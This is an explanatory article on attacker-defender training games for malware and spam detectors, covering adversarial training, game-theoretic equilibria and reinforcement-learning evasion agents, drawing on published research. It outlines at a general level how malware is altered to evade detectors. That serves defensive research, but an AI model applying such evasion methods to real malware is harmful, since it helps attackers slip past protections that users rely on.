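# Attacker-defender games for hardening security detection models

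## What does it mean to turn a security problem into a game between learning systems?

In computer security, an attacker-defender game is a way to train software that detects attacks. One program plays the attacker and tries to get malicious inputs past the detector. The detector plays the defender and trains on the ones it missed.

Suppose the detector scans and flags a piece of ransomware, a program that locks its victim's files and demands payment. The attacking program then alters part of the file without changing what it does when it runs, and submits the new version. The detector flags that version too, but after a few more changes the file passes as harmless. The defender's engineers add the altered file to the detector's training data, labeled "malicious", and retrain the detector. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models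 via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with 1,543 altered ransomware files, and the evasion rate (the share of attacks that succeed) fell from 12% to 8%.

### Detection models and their two errors

A detection model is a learned system that labels an input as malicious or harmless. The input might be a file, a stretch of network activity or a prompt to a language model. Engineers build the model from collected examples whose labels they already know, rather than from handwritten rules. They turn each example into a list of numbers and run a training algorithm that searches for a function from the numbers to the labels.

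*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset whose training set holds 2,626,000 files from 52 weeks, half of them malicious. The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products on uploaded files. A file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it, and as harmless if none does on a re-scan a month or more later. The dataset describes each file with up to 2,568 numbers, which record features such as its size, how often each byte value occurs, the contents of its headers and counts of telltale text patterns. All of these can be computed without running the file. The model that Joyce and colleagues trained on these numbers is a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. The model outputs a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm.

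Such a model can miss a malicious file or flag a harmless one. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. At a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, the model caught 94.48% of the malware in the 12 weeks after its training data ended.

A 1% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms because harmless files usually far outnumber malicious ones. In a batch of 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious, this detector would catch about 94 malicious files and also flag 99 harmless ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. Many uses therefore need a rate below 0.1%, which requires a stricter threshold and makes the detector miss more malicious files. Anderson and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit a strict threshold, because a file can look more like malware than like anything else and still score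 too low to raise an alarm.

### Why a fixed detector decays

Average catch rates are also a poor guide to how well a model detects files that someone has worked to disguise. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal had flagged at first. They scored their model with a measure that equals 1 when every malicious file ranks above every harmless one. The model scored 0.997 on the ordinary test files and 0.572 on the initially missed files. Part of that drop arose because malicious files were much rarer in the second test, which lowers the score by itself. Rarity can't be the main reason, though, because malware from 75 families absent from the training data was even rarer among the same harmless files, and the model scored 0.899 on it.

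Malware also changes over time. *Trident* (2026) cites earlier research which reported that malware developers often upload early versions of their work to public scanners and revise the code until nothing flags it. A detector that is never retrained can't adapt to these changes. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) followed seven kinds of Android malware detector over three years without retraining them. It measured their performance with F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are right. The detectors averaged 80.4 in their first month and 26.7 over the whole three years.

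Researchers call this decay concept drift, and attackers cause only part of it. Harmless software also changes as operating systems change. The measured size of the drift depends on the kind of file and the test method. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) studied 259,230 Android apps from five years and found that flawed test design had inflated the reported performance of many published detectors. Some studies had trained detectors on files newer than the test files, or had used an unrealistic proportion of malware. Without those flaws, performance fell by up to 50%. Drift was milder for Windows programs and PDF files, and Joyce and colleagues saw little decay over their 12 test weeks.

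The standard remedy is to have experts periodically label a selection of new files, then retrain the model on them. This works, but expert time is expensive, and nobody can label new malware until it turns up. A training game is meant to generate some of that malware before then.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model mislabels it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of such attacks for the US standards institute NIST, traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004, and the methods that made it famous in image recognition to 2013. Attackers who alter images usually try to keep the change too small for a person to notice. A malware author must instead ensure that the altered program still runs and does its damage.

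Adversarial training means training a model on inputs made to fool it, with the correct labels attached. McFadden and colleagues write it as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L\big(f_{\phi}(x'),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a file and $y$ its correct label. $f_{\phi}$ is the detector, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the detector's answer gets worse. $\Delta(x)$ is the set of all versions of the file that the attacker could produce using changes that the rules of the game allow. In the inner part, the attacker finds the version that the detector gets most wrong. In the outer part, the defender adjusts $\phi$ to keep the average loss on those worst versions low.

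Nobody can compute the formula's inner maximum exactly for real programs, so the defender trains on the worst versions that a particular attacker finds, and a weak attacker results in weak training. The formula also excludes versions outside $\Delta(x)$, so the training doesn't directly teach the detector to catch them.

Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among the few defences that have proved resilient to evasion. Models trained this way usually lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the training takes a lot of resources because someone has to keep generating new attacks.

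### An attacker that learns

To generate those attacks, the defender needs a program that gets better at evasion. If the program has access to the internals of the neural network it is attacking, it can use calculus to find which small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Often this isn't possible, because the attacker may get only a verdict, "malicious" or "harmless", and a file changes in discrete steps, several of which may be necessary before the verdict flips.

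Reinforcement learning suits this kind of problem. It trains a program, the agent, by trial and error towards a numerical reward. Hyrum Anderson, the lead researcher on the ransomware experiment, explained it to The Register (2017) with the arcade game Breakout, where an agent moves a paddle, scores a point for each brick the ball hits, and has to clear the wall to win. In the malware version the agent edits a file, and it wins when the file gets through. Four terms describe any such game, and McFadden and colleagues' attacker gives an example of each:

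- The *state* is the situation the agent faces, here a list of features of the partly altered Android app.
- An *action* is anything the agent can do next. It can apply one of its permitted changes, or submit the app to the detector.
- The *reward* is a number that follows each action. Every change costs a point and so does every failed submission, while a successful evasion earns more than an attempt can lose.
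- The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, a probability for each action in each state. Training adjusts it so that the total reward goes up, which in this case favours evasion with few changes and few submissions.

A policy is more useful to an attacker than a collection of adversarial examples, because it also works on new malware and can adapt when a detector rejects a file. McFadden and colleagues compared the two across 1,764 pairings of a practice detector with a target detector. Files altered to beat the practice detector got past the target 43.3% of the time, while the policy learned on the same practice detector succeeded 78.8% of the time when allowed up to twenty submissions per file.

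The defender does not have to learn in the same way as the attacker. In the ransomware round, the attacker used reinforcement learning, while the engineers retrained the detector on labelled examples. If both sides keep training against each other, this is called self-play.

Any result from such a game depends on its threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers by knowledge into white-box (full knowledge of the detector), black-box (little or none, perhaps only the ability to submit inputs and see the answers) and gray-box (anything in between). McFadden and colleagues' black-box attacker wants working malware to pass as harmless, can add code taken from harmless apps, and gets only verdicts from the target. For hardening, they switched to a white-box attacker. They reason that a defender has complete access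 to its own detector and should train against the strongest realistic opponent it can build.

A game in which the attacker's only goal is evasion also doesn't prepare the detector for attackers who corrupt its training data or extract private information from the model.

### Where the idea and the word come from

Anderson began presenting this work while he was technical director of data science at Endgame, a security company. SecurityWeek's *Bot vs Bot in Never-Ending Cycle of Improving Artificial intelligence* describes his August 2016 talk on "red team vs blue team gaming", in which an attacking algorithm keeps probing a defensive one, which learns from the probes. A year later, at the Black Hat security conference, he presented an agent that "literally plays a game against our model and tries to beat it", as he told Dark Reading (*Using AI to Break Detection Models*). The accompanying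 white paper, *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2017), gives two purposes for the agent, which are to map a malware detector's blind spots and to produce evasive files for adversarial training. Anderson didn't think real attackers were working at this level yet, and he wanted defenders to get there first.

The vocabulary came partly from the tools, and in the following two cases "game" owes more to video games than to game theory. Anderson's team built its software on OpenAI Gym, a toolkit popular for training agents on video games, and adopted some of its language, calling each malware file a "game". In April 2021 Microsoft published a post about "gamifying" machine learning for security, which also used Gym and started from video games, where the agent is the player, its commands are the actions, and winning is the reward.

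In Microsoft's game, by contrast, agents move through CyberBattleSim, a simulated company network, where an attacker tries to take over machines and a defender tries to detect and evict it. The agents learn a strategy, a sequence of steps across a network, whereas the lasting products of Anderson's game are a better detector and a set of altered files that any other detector can train on. Success at one game is poor evidence of success at the other, since an agent can become very good at containing a simulated intruder without ever labelling a real file.

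People also use "game" for public contests in which human attackers try to beat a defence and the organisers keep the attempts. Joyce and colleagues mention several for malware, with both attacking and defending sides. Human attackers don't need a reward function, and they can come up with moves that no engineer thought to list.

A game between learning systems differs from gamification in the everyday sense, which the paper *From game design elements to gamefulness* defined as "the use of game design elements in non-game contexts". Gamification uses points to motivate people, whereas the reward in a training game is a quantity that an algorithm maximises to improve a model. Deterding describes how websites and apps borrowed point scores, badges and leaderboards from games to keep their users active. Security departments do the same with staff. Cohen, Bitton and colleagues (2023), in *ConGISATA*,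 gave 70 people a phone app that tracked their security habits for five weeks, sent them mock attacks such as phishing messages, and ranked them on a leaderboard. The app users improved more on almost every criterion than people who got only reading material matched to their mistakes. The evidence for gamified security programmes as a whole is thinner. Gwenhure and Nam (2025), in *Gamified Cybersecurity Initiatives*, reviewed 12 empirical studies and judged the effectiveness of such programmes uncertain.

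### Winning the game and catching attackers

A defender who plays such a game well achieves a low evasion rate against the attacker in the game, but real attackers are not bound by the game's rules. McFadden and colleagues tested how much this matters by hardening detectors against an attacker that had only half of the available moves. The trained attacker then succeeded 8.7% of the time, and a differently designed attacker with the same moves succeeded 14.6% of the time, so the detectors' resistance was not specific to one attacker. When the trained attacker was also given the other half of the moves, it succeeded 91.3% of the time.

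Real attackers can also be cruder than the simulated ones. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords), in which researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from the pages the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple image edits and no optimisation. People who write malware and phishing pages are not bound by the fixed list of moves and predefined reward given to an attacker in a training game, so a detector that wins the game may not catch them.

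## What does game theory promise a defender, and on what conditions?

Game theory can guarantee that a detector will catch at least a certain share of attacks, whatever the attacker does within the rules of the game. To get this guarantee, the defender prepares for the attacker's best response, the strategy that does best against the defender's chosen strategy, rather than for the last attack. The guarantee depends on assumptions about what the attacker can do, knows and wants. It also requires a training procedure that finds the strategy the theory describes, and the most obvious procedure often fails to find it.

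### One problem inside another

In adversarial training, the defender minimises a loss that the attacker is trying to maximise. Researchers often write this as two linked problems. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, use a version that looks like this in the symbols of the earlier formula:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{\phi}(x_i+\delta_i^{*}(\phi)),\,y_i\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_i^{*}(\phi)\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S(x_i)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\phi}(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

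$S(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make to file $x$, and $x+\delta$ is the file after change $\delta$. For a harmless file, $S(x)$ contains only "no change", because malware authors can't edit other people's software. On the left, the defender picks the detector's parameters $\phi$. On the right, the attacker faces that detector and picks the change $\delta^{*}$ that scores best on the attacker's own measure, $L_{\text{atk}}$. Because $\delta^{*}$ depends on $\phi$, the defender has to allow for the attack changing whenever the detector does.

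If $L_{\text{atk}}$ equals $L$, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum. The two problems then reduce to the earlier min-max formula, where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of files that the moves in $S(x)$ can produce.

The two-level version is more general because it also covers attackers who care about profit or effort rather than the defender's losses as such.

### A detector with two tunings

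Suppose attackers know two tricks for disguising malware, A and B, and the engineers can tune their detector for either one. It catches these shares of the disguised files:

| | Attackers use trick A | Attackers use trick B |
|---|---|---|
| Detector tuned for A | 90% | 30% |
| Detector tuned for B | 20% | 80% |

Suppose the engineers start with the tuning for A. The attackers switch to B, and the detector catches 30% of their files. The engineers retune for B, the attackers go back to A, and the detector catches 20%. The engineers retune for A, and the cycle repeats. Each retuning looks like a success in the lab, where it catches 80% or 90% of the attacks that prompted it.

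Now suppose the engineers have the detector choose between tunings A and B at random for each file, with equal odds. It then catches trick A 55% of the time (the average of 90% and 20%) and trick B 55% of the time (the average of 30% and 80%). Even attackers who know these odds can't lower the catch rate by switching tricks.

No other mix guarantees more. If the detector uses the tuning for A on a share $q$ of files, it catches trick A with probability $0.2+0.7q$ and trick B with probability $0.8-0.5q$. Attackers will choose the trick that is caught less often, and that trick's catch rate is highest at $q=\tfrac12$. If the attackers use trick A on 5/12 of their files and trick B on the rest, either tuning catches 55%, so the engineers gain nothing by changing. The two mixes form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

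A strategy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against it than under equilibrium play. Always using the tuning for A has an exploitability of 25 percentage points, because attackers can push the catch rate from 55% at equilibrium down to 30%. Always using the tuning for B has an exploitability of 35 points. Using A 70% of the time and B 30% has an exploitability of 10 points, because attackers who notice the mix will stick to B and face a catch rate of 45%.

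Then somebody invents trick C, which each tuning catches only 10% of the time. Any mix of the two also catches it 10% of the time, so the guarantee falls to 10%. The coin flip still catches 55% of files that use A or B, but attackers who have C no longer need those tricks.

The coin flip has zero exploitability in this larger game because no other mix of the same tunings would catch more of C. A defender with zero exploitability is making the best use of the available detectors, but attackers may still be getting 90% of their files through. The only way to raise the guarantee is to build a new detector that catches C.

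If the engineers had left C out of $S(x)$, they would have calculated a guarantee of 55%. That figure would be correct for the game they had defined, but it would not hold against an attacker who had C. McFadden and colleagues' hardened Android detectors failed in a similar way when the attacker had moves that were not used in training.

### Who commits first

In a simultaneous game, each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other sees that commitment before responding.

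The order of commitment matters if neither side randomises. With only tricks A and B available, engineers who must commit first to a single tuning will tune for A and catch 30% of attacks. If the attackers must commit first to a single trick, they will choose B, the engineers will tune for B, and the detector will catch 80%. If both sides can randomise, the catch rate is 55% in either order. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) states that in zero-sum games the leader-follower solution is always the min-max solution, and that it is also an equilibrium of simultaneous play if swapping the minimum and the maximum leaves the value unchanged.

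Security researchers usually make the defender the leader. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) does so because it assumes attackers observe what the defender has committed to. In its example, a game ranger plans patrols using a prediction of where the elephants are. Poachers watch the patrols and, in the worst case, know where the elephants really are. A malware detector installed on customers' machines is in a similar position, and Jurečková and colleagues also make the defender the leader.

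Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reverse the roles in *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*. Community detection means finding groups in a network whose members have more links with each other than with outsiders, such as a money-laundering ring among bank customers. The attacker adds or deletes a few links to hide a chosen group, and the defender then edits the altered network to undo the damage. The paper shows that an equilibrium must exist because each side has only finitely many sets of edits to choose from.

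One test used a network of 5,304 researchers linked by joint papers and scored how well a chosen group was hidden among outsiders. The score was 34% before any attack and 45% after an attacker edited the network without planning for the defence. The defence lowered it to 36%. When the attacker planned for the defence and chose less conspicuous edits, the score stayed at 41%.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, objected to earlier models in which the attacker moves first. In those models, the attacker reveals how the data will change before the defender has to commit to a model, so the defender faces an ordinary training problem, which hardly seems adversarial. The objection is fair for malware detectors, which are already running when new malware arrives, but it has less force for a bank that analyses a network after launderers have altered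 it. The modeller therefore has to ask whether the defender can still change the defence after seeing the attack.

The 55% guarantee also assumes that attackers know the probabilities but not the outcome of each coin flip. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) points out that in practice followers more often see the action the leader actually took. If the engineers flip the coin once a month, attackers can probe the detector, work out which tuning is running and use the trick it catches less often. The detector then catches 30% in some months and 20% in others, an average of 25%, which is worse than the 30% it would catch if the engineers stayed with A.

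Flipping a coin to choose the tuning for each file fixes that problem but helps attackers who can resubmit without penalty, because a file that only one tuning catches will get through in two tries on average.

### Detectors that chase the last attack

The endless retuning in the example also happens with real learning algorithms. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) found it in an early model of spam filtering as a game. The filter was naive Bayes, which weighs the evidence from each word separately and adds it up. Each change to an email had a cost for the spammer, who earned a fixed amount if the email got through. He looked for the lowest-cost changes that would beat the filter and made them only if they cost less than he would earn. In the simplest version, this let him add up to 20 words.

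The defender's reply was a second filter. For each incoming email, it worked out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into that email, and added up their probabilities. This requires a lot of knowledge. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that:

- both sides know each other's costs and the original filter
- the spammer doesn't expect the filter to allow for him
- the filter's designers expect the spammer to play optimally
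- nobody has tampered with the original training data.

On 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam emails before any attack. Against the word-adding spammer, it missed all 481, while the filter that accounted for the spammer missed 93 and wrongly blocked no legitimate email. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam emails and the other filter missed 164.

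The false positives disappeared because the new filter is built on the assumption that spammers disguise their emails, so it treats an undisguised email that looks a bit like spam as probably legitimate. But if a spammer could easily have disguised an email and didn't, the filter's formula assigns it zero probability of being spam, and it would get through.

All of this covers one move by each side. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, it never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two values. The spammer padded his emails with words that the filter associated with legitimate mail. Those words then became common in spam, so they stopped helping once the filter was retrained, and he switched to others. A round later, the filter associated the original words with legitimate mail again, and he went back to them. To keep the experiment manageable, the spammer always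 treated the filter as if it were naive Bayes, although by then it was more complicated.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the classifier perfectly. They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to evade it, and gave efficient methods for doing this with linear classifiers. So an attacker's incomplete knowledge doesn't necessarily protect the defender, at least if the classifier is simple and the attacker can probe it.

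*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of cycling can go on forever. The paper treats adversarial training as alternating best response, in which the attacker finds the changes to the data that most hurt the current model, the defender fits a new model to the changed data, and they repeat. The model is linear, so it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The features are independent given the label, and each averages $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other. The attacker can shift any feature by up to $\varepsilon$.

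Suppose a weak feature averages $\mu=0.01$ for the positive class, and an attacker can shift it by $\varepsilon=0.02$. The model starts with a positive weight on the feature, so the attacker pushes the feature down and the average becomes $0.01-0.02=-0.01$. The defender fits this data and makes the weight negative. The attacker then pushes the feature up, the average becomes $0.03$, and the defender makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that whenever $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as $\mu$, the weight can't keep the same sign in two consecutive rounds. With enough such features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the model as a whole never converges.

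The game has an equilibrium, and the equilibrium model is unique. It puts zero weight on every feature that the attacker can push past zero. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts each weak feature just far enough that its average is zero in both classes, which leaves the defender nothing to learn from it. Alternating training uses a full-strength push instead, but that would do no more damage to the equilibrium model, which ignores the weak features. The attacker's shift plays the same role as the 5/12 mix in the worked example, which gives the engineers no reason to prefer either tuning.

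Balcan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 2,000 weak features and one strong feature that was right 70% of the time. Alternating training produced a model that was 100% accurate on unaltered data and 0% accurate under attack. They then wrote the attacker's best response into the defender's loss as a formula, so that the loss accounted for the attacker's reaction to any choice of weights. The resulting model was about 70% accurate both on unaltered data and under attack. This method solves the two-level problem as written, whereas alternating training treats the last attack as fixed. In this test, the guarantee reduced accuracy on unaltered data by about 30 points.

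In a second experiment, with images of handwritten digits, the alternating method did about as well as the other one when the defender took only one small training step per round. Extra steps adapted the defender more completely to the latest attack but lowered its accuracy under attack, by 10% with one extra step and by almost 20% with two.

These results come from a very simple setting. Balcan and colleagues have a formula for the attacker's best response because their model is linear. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) argues that equilibrium theory for adversarial training covers only toy models and players who don't change over time. Balcan and colleagues' attacker also alters both classes, while a malware author can alter only the malicious one, although Dalvi and colleagues' game cycled even with a spammer who altered only spam.

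### Playing against the past

One remedy is fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each side works out how often the other has used each strategy so far and plays the best response to that average. For example, the engineers might keep an archive of past attacks, half of them A and half B. The tuning for A catches 60% of the archive and the tuning for B catches 50%, so they use the tuning for A. The attackers respond with B, but one new file no longer makes the engineers retune. They switch only when B makes up more than 7/12 of the archive. Switches become less frequent, and over many rounds the shares approach the equilibrium, in which the engineers use each tuning half the time and the attacks are 5/12 A and 7/12 B.

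Over repeated rounds, the players' average strategies can approach an equilibrium, but their latest strategies may not. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that alternating best response doesn't converge in general games, although it does in some well-behaved ones. No-regret learning is a more general family of methods, in which a player's average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the game is convex for the player who minimises and concave for the one who maximises, the average strategies approach an equilibrium with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. Balcan and colleagues cite a proof that the individual strategies can keep cycling even as the averages converge. A defender who relies on this theory should therefore deploy a random choice among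 past detectors rather than the newest one.

Jurečková and colleagues take a middle approach and retrain a single malware detector on the attacks from every earlier round. A flexible detector may learn to catch several tricks at once, which neither tuning in the example can do, but the theorems about averages don't cover that case.

Another method, double oracle, builds up a population of strategies on each side:

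1. Start with a few detectors and a few attacks.
2. Work out the equilibrium of the small game between them.
3. Find the best detector against the current mix of attacks, and the best attack against the current mix of detectors.
4. Add both to the population and repeat until neither search finds an improvement.

In the example, suppose the engineers start with the tuning for A and the attackers with trick A. The attackers' search finds B, the engineers' search finds the tuning for B, and the next equilibrium is the 55% coin flip. The attackers' search then finds C if it covers C; otherwise the procedure stops at 55% and appears finished. The guarantee is only as good as the search for new attacks, and adding attackers who have all learned the same trick improves that search very little.

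Theory supports mixing detectors in this way. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) starts with any fixed classifier, finds the best attack on it, trains a second classifier against that attack and chooses between the two at random. With suitable probabilities, the mixture has a strictly lower worst-case risk than the original. No fixed classifier can be part of an equilibrium in this paper's game, although one can in Balcan and colleagues' game. The results differ because the 2020 attacker leaves an input alone if changing it wouldn't change the verdict, while Balcan and colleagues' attacker changes it regardless. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that if both sides may randomise, it makes no difference who moves first, and strategies arbitrarily close to equilibrium always exist.

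Equilibria can be hard to find. Modern detectors are often neural networks, whose loss is neither convex nor concave. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved that for such problems, any algorithm that works by evaluating the function and its gradient can need a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of variables. This holds even when the goal is only to find a point where neither side can gain much by a small step. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular detector is hard to train, but it does mean that nobody should expect a training method that always reaches an equilibrium.

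Jurečková and colleagues report a "practical" equilibrium, meaning that the evasion rate stopped falling over successive rounds with one attacking program. A stronger search might still find an attack that works.

### Attackers with aims of their own

The min-max formula assumes that the attacker wants whatever hurts the defender most. Brückner and Scheffer think this is often too pessimistic. A fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to block spam without blocking other email, and these goals aren't exact opposites. In their model, each side has its own objective. The filter's designers commit first, and the senders then change their emails, with a penalty that grows the further they move from the original. If several changes suit the senders equally well, the designers assume the senders will choose the one that is worst for the filter.

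Even two-level problems in which everything is linear are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all of them efficiently. Brückner and Scheffer found a special case that is easier to solve. If the senders' loss is smooth and convex, and they can give an email any combination of feature values, their best response is to move each email along a single direction determined by the filter's weights. The inner problem then reduces to one equation per email, and standard software can find a solution, though it may be only locally optimal. Real emails and programs can't have every combination of feature values, so this simplification assumes attackers can do more than they actually can.

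They compared their filters with several others on four collections of real email. Each filter trained on 400 early messages and was tested on later ones, in 20 successive batches per collection. Their best filter was significantly better than a standard support vector machine, an ordinary linear classifier, in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. It was better than the version that assumed a worst-case attacker in 48 comparisons and worse in 9. It was better than an earlier filter based on simultaneous play in 16 comparisons and worse in 14, so the order of moves made little difference here.

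The evidence supports modelling the attacker's real interests, but the test was mild because the spammers in those collections had never seen these filters and couldn't respond to them. The experiment measured how well each filter handled changes in spam over the years. On a collection covering only a few months, most of the filters did about equally well.

Brückner and Scheffer also explain that if the game isn't zero-sum, a defender who plays a simultaneous-move equilibrium can do arbitrarily badly when the attacker doesn't do the same, when there is more than one equilibrium, or when the attacker knows something about the detector beforehand. The coin flip in the worked example is safer, because in a zero-sum game its 55% also holds against attackers who play badly.

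False alarms are missing from the worked example as well. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, include them. Their defender faces an attacker with probability $p$ and an ordinary user otherwise. The attacker picks a pattern of behaviour $v$ and the defender picks a classifier $c$, at the same time, with these payoffs:

$$U_{\text{attacker}}=R(v)-c_d\,c(v)$$

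$$U_{\text{defender}}=-U_{\text{attacker}}-c_{fa}\,F(c)\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The attacker gains the reward $R(v)$ from behaviour $v$ and loses $c_d$ if the classifier flags it. The classifier's output $c(v)$ is 1 if it flags the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The defender loses what the attacker gains, plus $c_{fa}$ for every false alarm. $F(c)$ is the classifier's false-positive rate, and $(1-p)/p$ is the number of ordinary users per attacker. The game isn't zero-sum because of the false-alarm term, but the attacker can't change that term, so it doesn't affect the attacker's incentives. Dritsoula and colleagues can therefore solve the game as if it were zero-sum.

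In most cases the defender has to randomise, because the attacker would respond to a fixed classifier by choosing something it doesn't flag. The defender can randomise over simple threshold rules, each of which flags any behaviour that would earn an attacker more than a certain amount. With $|\mathcal{V}|$ possible patterns of behaviour, there are $2^{|\mathcal{V}|}$ possible classifiers but only $|\mathcal{V}|+1$ threshold rules, so the equilibrium becomes practical to compute.

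More rewarding attacks must face a higher chance of detection. The attacker will randomize between two attacks only if they have the same expected payoff, so the difference in detection probability has to equal the difference in reward divided by $c_d$, the attacker's penalty for getting caught. If that penalty is 10 and one attack's reward is 3 higher than another's, the defender should flag it 30 percentage points more often. The attacker mostly imitates ordinary users, but only in the ways that give it the highest payoff.

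Dritsoula and colleagues state the limits of their model. It assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught, which is reasonable for a malicious app that makes money before the store removes it, but wrong for a spam email that nobody sees. It also assumes that both sides know all the costs and that there is only one kind of attacker. They say that with two or more kinds, the game would differ significantly and they could no longer write it as a single table of payoffs.

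## How is a malware detector trained against an attacker that learns?

To harden a detector this way, engineers need a program that searches for the attacker's best response, and a routine that teaches the detector what the program found. In the two-level formula, the search works on the inner problem and the retraining works on the outer one. Most published systems run much the same loop:

1. Pick a malicious file that the detector currently catches.
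2. Apply one of the permitted moves, which should leave the program working.
3. Submit the altered file to the detector.
4. Reward the attacker if the file passes as harmless. If it doesn't, keep changing it until it passes or the attempts run out.
5. Do this for many files and save every version that got through.
6. Add the saved versions to the detector's training data, labelled "malicious", and retrain.
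7. Attack the new detector and go round again.

The attacker is allowed to change a Windows program in a few broad ways: editing descriptive data the program doesn't need to run, adding content it never uses, compressing the file, and swapping instructions for equivalent ones. Android attackers mostly add features and remove none, because removing one could break the malware. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) also hardens detectors with reinforcement learning, using changes to real programs rather than to the numbers computed from them.

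### Learning a sequence of changes

Anderson and colleagues released their attacker and its training environment as gym-malware. The attacker played against a set of decision trees trained on 100,000 files, which caught about 90% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. At each turn, the attacker received 2,350 numbers describing the file and chose a type of change, and the software filled in the details at random. The attacker earned 10 points if the file evaded detection and nothing otherwise. It could make up to ten changes per file and 50,000 in total during training.

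Most changes earned nothing, so the agent had to work out which of them had contributed to a later success. It did this by estimating the long-term value of making change $a$ to a file in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s,\;a_t=a\,\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a file evades the detector on its third change. The third change gets credit for 10 points, the second for 9 and the first for 8.1. Over many files, changes that tend to lead to evasion end up with high estimates.

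A useless change also gets credit if it was part of a successful sequence, and longer sequences contain more useless changes. This was one reason to limit the agent to ten turns. The other was that, given more turns, the agent tended to repeat a single change over and over, which sometimes beat the detector but produced files that were easy to recognise as the agent's work.

The agent learned very little. On files that neither it nor the detector had trained on, it did barely better than a program that chose changes at random:

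| Malware | Evasion rate, trained agent | Evasion rate, random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a malware family) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

Each row is based on at most 200 files, so a difference of one percentage point is about two files. When the agent succeeded, it usually needed fewer changes than the random program.

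The retraining result, a drop from 12% to 8% on ransomware, has a further weakness. Anderson and colleagues attacked the retrained detector with the same agent that had learned to beat the old one, without training the agent again. The test therefore shows that the new detector was better against an attacker that did not adapt to it.

### Slot machines and pruning

Song, Li and colleagues (2020) argued in *MAB-Malware* that the attacker didn't need to plan sequences of changes. Most of the permitted changes to a Windows program have little effect on one another and produce the same file in any order. When they examined files that had evaded detection, usually only one or two of the changes had been necessary.

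MAB-Malware modelled the attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has a limited number of plays on slot machines with unknown odds and tries to win as often as possible. Each machine represents a change to the file together with the content used in that change, because content that got one file past the detector will often work in another. Gym-malware instead drew new content at random every time.

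The attacker chooses its moves by Thompson sampling. It keeps two counts for each machine, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1. It adds 1 to $\alpha$ when the machine's change helps a file get through and 1 to $\beta$ when it fails. Before each move, it draws a random number for each machine from that machine's $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution, whose average is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and plays the machine with the highest draw.

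Suppose one change has worked eight times and failed twice, so its draws come from $\text{Beta}(9,3)$ and average 0.75. Draws for an untried change come from $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and they will be higher a quarter of the time. The attacker therefore mostly uses changes that have worked but keeps testing others, and it tests poor ones less often as their failures add up.

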